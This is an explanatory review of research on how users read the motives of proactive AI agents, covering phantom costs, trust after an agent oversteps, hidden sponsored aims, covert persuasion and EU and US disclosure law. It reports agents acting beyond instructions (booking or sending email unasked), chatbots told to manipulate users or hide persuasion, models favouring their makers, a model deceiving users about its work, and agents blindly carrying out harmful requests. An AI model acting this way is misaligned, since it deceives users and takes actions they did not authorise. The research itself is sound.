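An unprompted offer of help can put people off without making them doubt the agent's motives. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether unrequested help makes people feel less competent. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others read that a message had popped up saying "Hey, let me help you with this" and offering to work on ideas. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

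Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, how likely they were to use it in future and how much it would improve their work. The second experiment, with 571 workers, used an invented PowerPoint add-on that either helped on request, offered help and waited for an answer, or delivered a finished draft without being asked. The average ratings were as follows.

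| Helper | How the help began | Threat to self | Willingness to accept | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | User asked | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80 |
| Colleague | Helper offered | 2.83 | 5.46 | 73 |
| ChatGPT | User asked | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | Helper offered | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57 |
| PowerPoint add-on | User asked | 2.47 | 5.38 | 59 |
| PowerPoint add-on | Helper offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 52 |
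| PowerPoint add-on | Helper delivered a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 | 56 |

People found a colleague much more threatening when the colleague offered help unasked (*d* of about 0.8, calculated from the published averages and spreads), but ChatGPT only slightly more so (about 0.24). Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either helper. The increase was smaller for ChatGPT because people found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it. Harari and Amir think a colleague's help is easier to accept because colleagues trade favors, which people don't do with software.

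In the second experiment, unrequested help was more threatening than requested help (*d* of about 0.3) whether or not the agent waited for permission, and the two kinds of unrequested help did not differ reliably from each other. Approval prompts like those in dots, Muse and Spark protect users from mistakes, but they appear only after the agent has made an unrequested offer, which may already have suggested that the user needed help.

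People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected less from it. The researchers did not vary the feeling of threat separately, so another reaction, such as irritation at being interrupted, could have caused both responses. The choice of task probably mattered too, because a presentation shows colleagues and clients how capable a person is, while few people take pride in how well they monitor an internet bill.

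Neither experiment included a question about the helper's mind or motives, so the results don't show whether people who felt criticized saw a mind behind the offer. The offer might just have reminded them that the presentation was going badly.

### Phantom costs

Phantom costs are hidden motives or risks that people infer when an offer seems too generous without explanation. The psychologist Andrew Vonasch and colleagues first studied them in dealings between people. In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept a cookie from a stranger if they weren't also offered money to eat it. In another, they chose a $205 airline ticket over a $15 one, imagining, for example, that the cheap airline's planes often crashed. More people accepted the cheap flight when the researchers explained that its seats were uncomfortable, even though this was a real drawback.

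Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, give three conditions for the effect.

1. People expect others to act in their own interest.
2. An offer is so generous that it violates this expectation.
3. People have no explanation that seems sufficient to account for the generosity.

When all three hold, people supply the missing explanation themselves, and it is usually unflattering. Vonasch and colleagues call this account the Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation, or HOSE. People then weigh the benefits of the offer against its stated costs and its phantom costs:

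net value = benefit − stated cost − phantom cost

Suppose the bill agent finds a supplier that charges $15 a month less, which saves $180 a year. If the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden $300 fee, the phantom cost is $30, and the offer is still worth $150. Now suppose the agent instead offers a year of free internet, worth $780, and gives no reason. The user might be 90 percent sure of a catch that would cost $1,000. The phantom cost is $900 and the offer is worth −$120, so the user turns down what looks like the better deal. The user might change their mind if the agent explained in a sentence that the supplier is new to the area and wants customers.

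Products can raise the same suspicion as offers. Users may wonder why Muse is mostly free, and Meta's plan to take a cut of transactions could reassure them, as uncomfortable seats reassured the airline passengers.

#### A parking spot and ten dollars

The 2026 experiment tested whether these suspicions depend on how human the agent looks. The researchers analyzed answers from 664 Americans, who imagined that they were looking for parking in an unfamiliar area when a robot or a man called out to them and pointed to a free spot. A picture showed one of five robots, ranging from Jibo, which hardly resembles a person, to Geminoid, an android copy of its inventor, or it showed the inventor himself. In half the versions, the agent also promised $10 to anyone who parked there.

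The $10 raised the average rating for phantom costs from 3.10 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 1.15). People were most suspicious of the human, then of Geminoid, and least suspicious of the other four robots, which did not differ from one another. The $10 increased suspicion by about the same amount whoever offered it. It also made people less likely to park. In the researchers' statistical model, suspicion reduced the chance of accepting by about 28 percentage points and the money's other effects raised it by 11, for a net drop of 17.

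The agent approached the driver unasked in every version of the experiment. Average suspicion was below the middle of the scale in the versions without the $10, so an unrequested offer need not arouse strong suspicion if it is modest and makes sense. The experiment cannot show whether approaching unasked affected suspicion, because no driver asked the agent for a spot.

Lebrun and colleagues predicted that people who saw more humanlike qualities in an agent would suspect it more, but across participants, those people suspected it less. The measure combined several impressions that were related to suspicion in different ways. People who found the agent friendly or rational suspected it less, people who found it creepy suspected it more, and those who found it lifelike suspected it very slightly more. The link between friendliness and lower suspicion is partly circular, because "trustworthy"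 was one of the words that counted toward friendliness. Participants also rated the agent after they heard the offer, so their suspicion could have shaped their impression of it.

The participants' explanations are stronger evidence about mind perception. People more often explained a robot's offer by its programming, its job or a malfunction when it offered only the spot, and more often mentioned what it wanted or intended when it added $10. Because the researchers assigned the offers at random, the added $10 must have caused this difference. People may therefore see a mind in an agent because its behavior has made them suspicious, as players in the money games did when they received an unfair share.

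#### A car for $5,000

An earlier experiment varied the seller's autonomy. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. A human salesman or a robot offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. Some participants read that the seller was highly competent, thought independently and set its own prices. Others read that it had limited competence and had to negotiate the price with the manager.

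Participants were less suspicious of the robot than of the salesman because they thought it was less self-interested. According to the 2026 paper by Lebrun and colleagues, the seller's autonomy made people more suspicious of the seller and the manager, but not of the car. They suspected both of ulterior motives even when the seller had little autonomy.

The most surprising result is that people suspected the manager, Steve, more when the seller set its own prices. The researchers had predicted less suspicion, and Vanneste and Puranam's theory also implies that people should look less at whoever stands behind a more independent agent. Participants may have wondered what motive a manager had for letting a seller give cars away. If users of AI agents react in the same way, an agent's independence will not make them forget the company behind it, at least when the company is as visible as Steve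 was in the story.

The autonomous seller was also more competent, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of autonomy and skill. A competent seller that gives away $26,500 looks as if it has a plan, whereas a less competent one may have made a mistake. Autonomy in this experiment meant freedom to set prices, which is different from starting a conversation unprompted.

The huge discount made people both more suspicious and more willing to buy. The $10 parking offer had the reverse effect, and the HOSE model can account for both results. Ten dollars is too little to make up for an imagined danger, but $26,500 off a car may be worth the risk of a bad engine.

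### Trust after an overstep

First impressions matter less once an agent has a record. In the scenario study by Oh and colleagues, participants read logs of a simulated agent's week and rated their trust in it out of 5 on Days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the user is taking a language class and has told the agent to always ask before adding anything to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposes a review session and waits for an answer. On Day 4, it books a session without asking and then reports exactly what it did. The session fits the user's calendar and causes no problems.

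On average, an overstep of this kind reduced trust by 1.86 points, while a return to good behavior raised it by 1.27. In the logs where the agent overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated the agent's final action as appropriate (4.71). Every booking was correct, so participants had no reason to doubt the agent's competence. But they had learned that it might ignore an instruction, and one day of good behavior was not enough to show that it had stopped doing so.

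Developers could easily miss this reaction. Oh and colleagues also used language models to judge how far a user would trust each agent, and these ratings depended mostly on how well the agent did the work. The models rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence, even though it went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52 percent of cases.

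*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied people using a real agent, OpenClaw. Twenty computer science students who had never used it before gave it five tasks in a 45-minute session with made-up files and a test email account. After each task, they answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. It fell to 3.10 when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. The students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task.

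Pochampally and colleagues had considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. Students could still look at the file before submitting it, while the email had already reached someone else. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what one would have authorized, even if it did the job well.

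The students also gave the email the lowest score for success (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. And since they had requested the email, their reaction concerns approval more than initiative. The schedule task came closer to showing initiative, because OpenClaw saved a file that nobody had asked for. Eight students were surprised to find it, and one complained that the agent had not mentioned it.

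### When users trust too much and when they suspect

Initiative is most likely to make users over-trust an agent when its help is modest, correct and easy to explain. A small saving on a bill gives the user no reason to look for a catch, and after a run of correct alerts the user may take the agent's loyalty for granted or stop checking its work. The low rates of noticing in the study by Li and colleagues suggest that many users would then miss a bad recommendation.

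Users are more likely to be suspicious when an agent makes a strangely generous offer without giving a reason, or when it does something that they cannot undo and other people can see. Help with work they are proud of can also put them off, whatever they think of the agent's motives. In all these cases, users react to how an action looks, which is a poor guide to whom the agent serves. An agent that secretly favored a paying supplier would arouse little suspicion if it offered savings of $15 a month, while an honest agent that found a genuine offer of a year's free internet might seem to be running a scam. An explanation can also allay suspicion merely by seeming sufficient, and Lebrun and colleagues warn that designers could use what they know about phantom costs to conceal malicious intent.

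The same person can have both reactions. Of the 20 students who used OpenClaw, 14 thought it more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 thought it more risky, so at least 12 thought both. The car buyers who saw the huge discount were, on average, both more suspicious and more willing to buy. A user can also come to trust an agent and later lose that trust, for example when it sends good alerts for months and then sends an email it should not have sent.

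A suspicious user can still trust an agent too much, because the suspicion may be about the wrong thing. Suppose the bill agent receives no commission but has misread the rival supplier's price, which goes up after three months. A user who suspects a commission might look for evidence of one, find none, and send the cancellation letter without checking the price.

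## Whether users can tell what an agent is for and whom it serves

A user can attribute a goal to an agent that doesn't have it, for example by suspecting that the bill agent earns a commission when it doesn't. A user can also miss a goal the agent does have, such as favoring one supplier because it was instructed to. Or a user can notice a goal but mistake the operator's goal for the agent's own.

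Being wrong about whose goal an agent is pursuing can matter even when the user sees which way the agent is pushing. Someone who thinks an assistant keeps mentioning its own features because it is eager to help has less reason to ask whether the subscription is worth the money than someone who remembers that the company wants to keep its subscribers.

Whose goal an agent serves also matters legally. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that buys a product for less than its user was willing to pay, but from the more expensive of two sellers, because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user has no complaint, yet the agent has breached the duty of loyalty that a human agent would owe. The paper also discusses an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which a company's assistant declines to give information about a competitor's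 product. An AI agent that did this would legally be the agent of the company that deployed it, not of the person using it.

Most studies give the agent a hidden goal, which lets researchers measure how often users miss it. Few also include an agent with no hidden goal, which researchers need to measure how often users imagine one.

### An offer to rebook a flight

Suppose an agent messages its user, unasked, and offers to move their Friday flight to an earlier one. The message could have three causes. The user may have set a price alert. The model may have compared the booking with the calendar and guessed that the user would like to be home for a dinner. Or the operator may have instructed the agent to offer rebookings to meet a sales target.

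Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the message should change the user's mind. It multiplies how likely each cause was beforehand by how likely that cause was to produce this particular message:

P(cause | message) = P(cause) × P(message | cause) / P(message)

P(message) is the sum of these products for all three causes. In the table below, all the starting numbers are invented.

| Cause | Belief before reading | Chance of offering a more expensive flight | Belief after such an offer | Chance of offering a cheaper flight | Belief after such an offer |
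|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's price alert | 50% | 2% | 5% | 90% | 75% |
| Model's guess at a need | 30% | 30% | 45% | 40% | 20% |
| Operator's sales target | 20% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 5% |

For the sales target and a more expensive flight, the product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The products for all three causes add up to 0.20, so the probability of a sales target rises from 20 to 50 percent. If the same cause leads to another such offer, the probability rises to about 65 percent. A cheaper flight would instead lower it from 20 to 5 percent. Polite wording should not change the user's belief, because the agent would write politely in every case.

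The cheaper flight is reassuring only if the operator isn't trying to look helpful. Suppose the operator instructs the agent to make offers mainly when it can present them as savings, which raises the chance of a cheaper flight under a sales target from 15 percent to 90. The user should then put the probability of a sales target at 24 percent, about where it began.

A user who starts with almost no suspicion will also learn little. If they give the sales target a 2 percent chance, the price alert 60 percent and the model's guess 38 percent, even the more expensive flight raises the chance of the sales target only to 7 percent. Many people may start with this little suspicion. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposes that people infer fewer ulterior motives in an AI than in a human, which fits the earlier finding that car buyers suspected a robot less than a salesman.

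Forgetting has the opposite effect. A user who no longer remembers the price alert will rule it out as the cause and, before looking at the price, assign a 60 percent probability to the model's guess and 40 percent to the sales target. If the alert was the real cause, forgetting it has doubled the user's suspicion of the operator, and they may also imagine costs that don't exist, such as a hidden fee.

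The calculation treats the causes as alternatives, but they can combine. The user's own alert can start the run while the operator's instructions determine which airline the agent proposes. A user who learned about the alert would then know why the message came on Tuesday, but not whom the choice of flight serves.

Models will follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently steered them toward it. The paper then tested remedies that users without technical skills could use. The best was a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Users can thus sometimes get a fair answer without knowing whether the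 first one was biased. But they have to think of asking, and they have little reason to when an offer needs only a "yes".

### A companion with hidden strategies

People usually judge an agent over many messages, which should give them more evidence. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied what users infer over time. They built a companion chatbot, Day, and 22 adults chatted with it in about nine sessions each over an average of 26 days. Before each session, a Google model read the whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile of the user, a list of shared memories, advice on how to talk to the user and goals for the conversation. The goals for one participant included understanding the roots of their guilt. An Anthropic model then wrote Day's messages with this plan in its input.

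Day also followed one of two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, it stayed on a subject, asked probing questions and persisted when the user tried to deflect. Under the "horizontal" strategy, its prompt included instructions to "get bored" and to want to learn new things about the user, so it often changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, and 18 of the 22 participants experienced both. Participants knew that Day was an AI that imitated human behavior but did not know about the strategies.

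Half of the participants (11 of 22) said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of the way it asked questions. One felt pushed and wanted time to relax. Another tried to drop a topic and was startled when Day objected that it was "invested now". A third said Day had a mind of its own because it told her, while she was venting about a problem, that it was more curious about something else. She liked this because ChatGPT tended to agree with her and she would keep spiraling. Another participant brought up a trauma, and Day said it was bored. She took the remark as a sign of resilience, not dismissal, and adjusted her topics.

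The participants who sensed an agenda were right that there was one, but to the extent that they thought it was Day's own, they were wrong. Day's boredom and persistence both came from prompts by researchers who wanted a friendly chatbot that was good at drawing out personal information. At least two participants did keep the researchers in mind, and tailored what they told Day to a study they knew was about values.

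In a final interview, the researchers showed participants Day's profile of them and its memories, goals and strategies. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterward. Until then, one had "no clue" that Day had conversational goals. Another now thought of Day as "the mastermind of our conversation", which still treated Day as the planner and left out the people who built it. Half reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, and now realized that the horizontal version of Day never went deeper with anyone.

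Others cared less. One said that people don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Another was glad that the design had kept Day from being dull, but would have preferred not to know about it, for fear of constantly looking for "hooks". Participants also kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on". They may still have understood the explanation, since people can take the intentional stance toward a chatbot while knowing exactly who wrote its prompt.

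The study cannot show how often users of ordinary products would sense an agenda. Its 22 participants were mostly young and well educated, and the researchers recruited them through personal networks. Every version of Day had a strategy, so the study also cannot show how many people would have seen an agenda in a chatbot without one. Day also posed as a human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it replied that it was not an AI. People have much more reason to attribute private wishes to a companion that claims to eat lunch and get bored than to a flight assistant. Participants decided when each chat began and ended, so Day took the initiative only within conversations, by pressing a question or changing the subject.

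### Sponsored books and harmful advice

Day's persistent questions drew attention to its strategy. A commercial aim is harder to notice because a sponsored recommendation looks like the help the user asked for.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalog of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first. The other three were instructed to persuade people to choose them. Of these three, one was also instructed to hide what it was doing, and another showed a "Sponsored" label after warning participants that the chatbot would promote some products.

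Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The last column of the table gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, averaged across participants and counting those who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
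| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

If people had chosen at random, the figures in the middle column would be about 20 percent. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

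Only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and only 14.6 percent did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, with 80 percent of the books they named being correct in the first group and 68 percent in the second. People had more trouble becoming suspicious at all, like the airline passenger who sees a 2 percent chance that there is a sales target.

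The chatbot's methods may help explain this. It praised sponsored books almost every time, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. A user looking for a sales pitch in the recommendation itself would miss these tactics. The link to success is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

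Failing to notice the chatbot's aim did not obviously leave people worse off. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. However, an e-book is cheap, and people might be more careful when buying a flight.

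An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), placed personalized advertising in a chatbot's replies. Of its 179 participants, 49 percent noticed no ads even when the chatbot included a disclosure. In real assistants, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), companies still mostly use clearly labeled ads separate from the answer, such as those below ChatGPT's responses. The experiments therefore indicate what users would overlook if companies moved promotion into the answer.

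#### Agents that wanted users to choose badly

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some of the agents had a hidden aim that would harm the user. In the emotional scenarios, people who talked to these agents switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for a neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60 percent, compared with 28 or 36 percent for the neutral agent (the paper gives both figures). Giving the agent a set of psychological tactics made little difference.

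Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still found the manipulative agents helpful, depending on the agent and the type of decision. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, but some people mentioned them. In the financial scenarios, 13.2 percent did so after talking to the simpler manipulative agent and 28.9 percent after talking to the one with tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 percent. These are minimum rates, because some people may not have mentioned their suspicions.

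This study did include an honest agent, which nobody suspected in the financial scenarios and only 2.5 percent of participants suspected in the emotional ones. In this setting, people missed goals more often than they invented them. But the participants were there to get advice, and the readers in the book experiment were there to choose a book. Users might be more suspicious of an agent that approaches them unasked, whether or not it deserves suspicion, but neither experiment tested this.

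#### Aims that come from training

Users can't rely on the rules that companies publish for their models to tell them what an agent is for and whom it serves. OpenAI's rules forbid an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out certain viewpoints. Yet Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Users could notice the omission only if they already knew the missing facts.

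*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that even long-time users of an assistant cannot reliably tell whether its replies serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. An assistant optimized for engagement may approve of a judgment it should question, and most people take approval as good service.

### Noticing an aim and being moved by it

Several experiments suggest that whether people notice an agent's hidden aim is only loosely related to whether they resist it.

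Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

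Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. A single conversation with open persuasion shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and open persuasion had an effect of 0.36.

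People noticed the covert attempt slightly, rating the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with the unmodified chatbot did. They trusted it just as much, but were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Only the open attempt changed people's minds, even though it was far more obvious (1.55 standard deviations on the question about persuasion).

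The covert chatbot also had few chances to persuade. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants assigned to this chatbot never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. When the subject did come up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the weaker effect, though. Among people who received the chatbot's arguments because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

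A chatbot that sells books does not have to wait for a chance to mention books, because the customer has already raised the subject. This probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. It must also be easier to change which of two unfamiliar novels someone picks than to change what they think about government payments.

A proactive agent could raise subjects without being asked, which would give its operator more chances to influence a user but also give the user more chances to notice. Velez and colleagues recall how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. An offer to rebook a flight is less likely to arouse suspicion than a lecture on basic income, because it fits something the user is already doing.

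Participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, and the researchers deliberately kept the covert instruction mild, so the experiment may have produced a smaller shift than users would experience elsewhere. But the researchers also chose an issue on which most people don't have firm views, and a more familiar political question might have produced an even smaller shift.

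#### Arguing with the advice instead of the motive

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an agent with a harmful hidden aim for advice. When someone asked about managing money, for example, the agent might nudge them toward risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. On average, their beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the agent's position, and they rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7. The others saw notices identifying the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points on average, and they rated their trust at 3.51.

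Even people who saw these notices rarely confronted the agent about its motives, doing so in only 4.6 percent of their messages. They disputed what it said in 28.4 percent and put up no resistance in 40.5 percent. People who challenged its motives more often did not reliably move less toward its position. Doubting an agent's loyalty apparently doesn't help users identify which parts of its advice to reject.

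People can also resist an agent's aim without recognizing it. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a brief, well-timed warning reduced the share of people who followed a chatbot's manipulative recommendations from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. The warning did not measurably increase how often people flagged the manipulation or said they had been aware of it.

Even a careful reader may find little evidence of manipulation in an agent's wording. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) applied nine automated measures of manipulation and persuasion to 1,035 conversations in which people sought everyday advice, many of them from a model with a hidden aim. Only one measure, a general rating of persuasiveness, was reliably linked to how far people's beliefs moved, and the link was weak. In the study by Smith and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed only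 moderately about which manipulative tactics appeared in 100 of their own agent's replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

If users can tell so little about the motive from the wording, they need to learn about it from somewhere else. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) reviews older consumer research which found that people examine a recommendation more closely once they think of the seller's commercial motive. Sales commissions are familiar, but the people who discussed basic income had no obvious reason to wonder what a chatbot stood to gain from changing their views.

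### When a request outlives its reason

An agent with no hidden aim may still not share its user's purpose. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) describe blind goal-directedness, an agent's tendency to pursue the goal in a request regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They tested nine models on 90 computer tasks of three kinds.

- Some requests looked harmless until the agent reached the material involved. For example, a user asked the agent to share meeting notes that turned out to contain private remarks.
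- Some requests were ambiguous. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder held two scripts and the wrong one deleted all the files.
- Some requests were contradictory or impossible. In one, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full permission to read and change them.

On average, the models showed an intention to go ahead in 80.8 percent of tasks and carried out the unwanted action in 41.3 percent. "Intention" refers only to the reasoning and actions that a model proposed. The contradictory and impossible requests produced the highest rate of intention (87.4 percent) but the lowest rate of completion (28.9 percent), because nearly half of them could not be done. Models sometimes justified a harmful step simply by noting that the user had requested it.

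The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behavior, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in daily use. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Another AI model scored the runs, and it agreed with human judges 94 percent of the time on a sample of 48.

Someone who asks an agent to protect confidential files will probably assume that it wants the files to be safe. This goal is also invented, and though it is more charitable than suspecting the agent of secretly working for someone else, it can do more damage because it gives the user no reason to check. The agent in the test pursued the permission setting named in the request, and its behavior did not depend on whether the files ended up protected. Agents have also exceeded their instructions in tests, so a user cannot assume that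 the wording of a request limits what an agent will do.

The risk is greater with a persistent agent, because it may act on a request months after the reason for it has disappeared. Suppose the user of the flight agent set the price alert to be home for a dinner on Friday, and the host has since cancelled the dinner. When the price falls, the agent offers the earlier flight. The operator has no sales target, and the offer comes from the user's own alert. But a user who has forgotten why they wanted to fly early, and who believes the agent is looking after their Friday evening, may well accept.

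## What disclosure rules require and whether disclosure corrects the error

Suppose the agent that offers to move a Friday flight adds three sentences to its message: "I am an AI. I'm writing because the price alert you set in May went off. The airline pays my operator a commission if you accept." The first sentence is an identity disclosure. The second is a trigger disclosure, which explains why the agent acted now, and the third is an interest disclosure, which reveals whose interests the agent's instructions serve. As of December 2026, the law deals mostly with identity, although most people who misjudge their own agent's goals already know that it is an AI.

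### What each disclosure could correct

An identity disclosure doesn't help the user work out why the agent offered the flight. The agent would say "I am an AI" whether the offer came from the price alert, the model's guess at a need or the operator's sales target, so the statement should not change how likely the user thinks each explanation is. The disclosure is more useful to someone who thinks a human is writing, such as a landlord who gets an email from a tenant's AI agent, or a lonely person whose companion claims to eat pizza. It could stop them from imagining human motives behind the message.

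A trigger disclosure mainly helps when users have attributed to the agent a goal it does not have. For example, a reminder about the price alert would give a user who has forgotten it less reason to suspect a sales target. If the agent also mentioned that the user had wanted to be home for a dinner, the user might remember that the host has cancelled it. But the alert does not explain the choice of airline. A true explanation of the timing could help hide a commission by making the user less likely to look for one.

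An interest disclosure informs users of goals they would otherwise miss, and it can stop them from mistaking the operator's goal for the agent's own. If users believe the disclosure, it can also clear an honest agent of suspicion. However, operators can disclose only the aims they know about. A tendency that emerged in training, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of deceiving users about its work, would not appear in any list of instructions.

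### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes an exception when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, did not postpone it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form. It applied to systems already on the market and ended on December 2.

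According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty applies even when an assistant messages first, as long as information can flow both ways. Simple automatic replies that involve no AI, such as out-of-office emails, are exempt. A reminder app that sends fixed text would therefore be exempt, but an OpenClaw alert that the user can answer would be covered. Publishing a system under a free, open-source license does not exempt its provider.

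The Commission also wants an agent to disclose the person it is acting for, so that people know who delegated authority to it and who is accountable. This helps the landlord, who learns which tenant the agent is writing for, much more than it helps the tenant. The flight agent could truthfully state that it acts for the traveler even if its operator's instructions favored one airline. The Commission's advice on agents does not require them to explain why they acted at a particular moment.

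The Commission's transparency guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content in July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a Commission web page last updated on November 5, describes them as adopted and offers translations.

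Other EU laws come closer to requiring disclosure of interests. Consumer law forbids businesses from misleading customers about the main characteristics of a service, including by omission. Online platforms must also explain the main factors that determine how their recommender systems rank items. But the Commission notes that recommender systems do not normally interact directly with users, so the ranking rule is a poor fit for an agent that recommends a flight in conversation.

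Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. But the Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when companies in the same group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. This probably includes agents such as dots and Gemini Spark.

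#### California, New York and China

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies disclose anyway because users could sue. The rules are stricter for users the operator knows are minors. Under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, operators must tell these users that they are interacting with AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuing interaction.

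New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. It covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personal conversation, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its definition of a companion includes a form of initiative, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), operators must notify users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

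The three-hour rules in both states suit long chats better than a companion that sends a short message every few hours, because it is unclear whether such messages count as one continuing interaction. Neither state's notice covers what triggered a message or the operator's interests. An assistant that messages first about bills or flights would probably fall outside both laws because it does not offer companionship.

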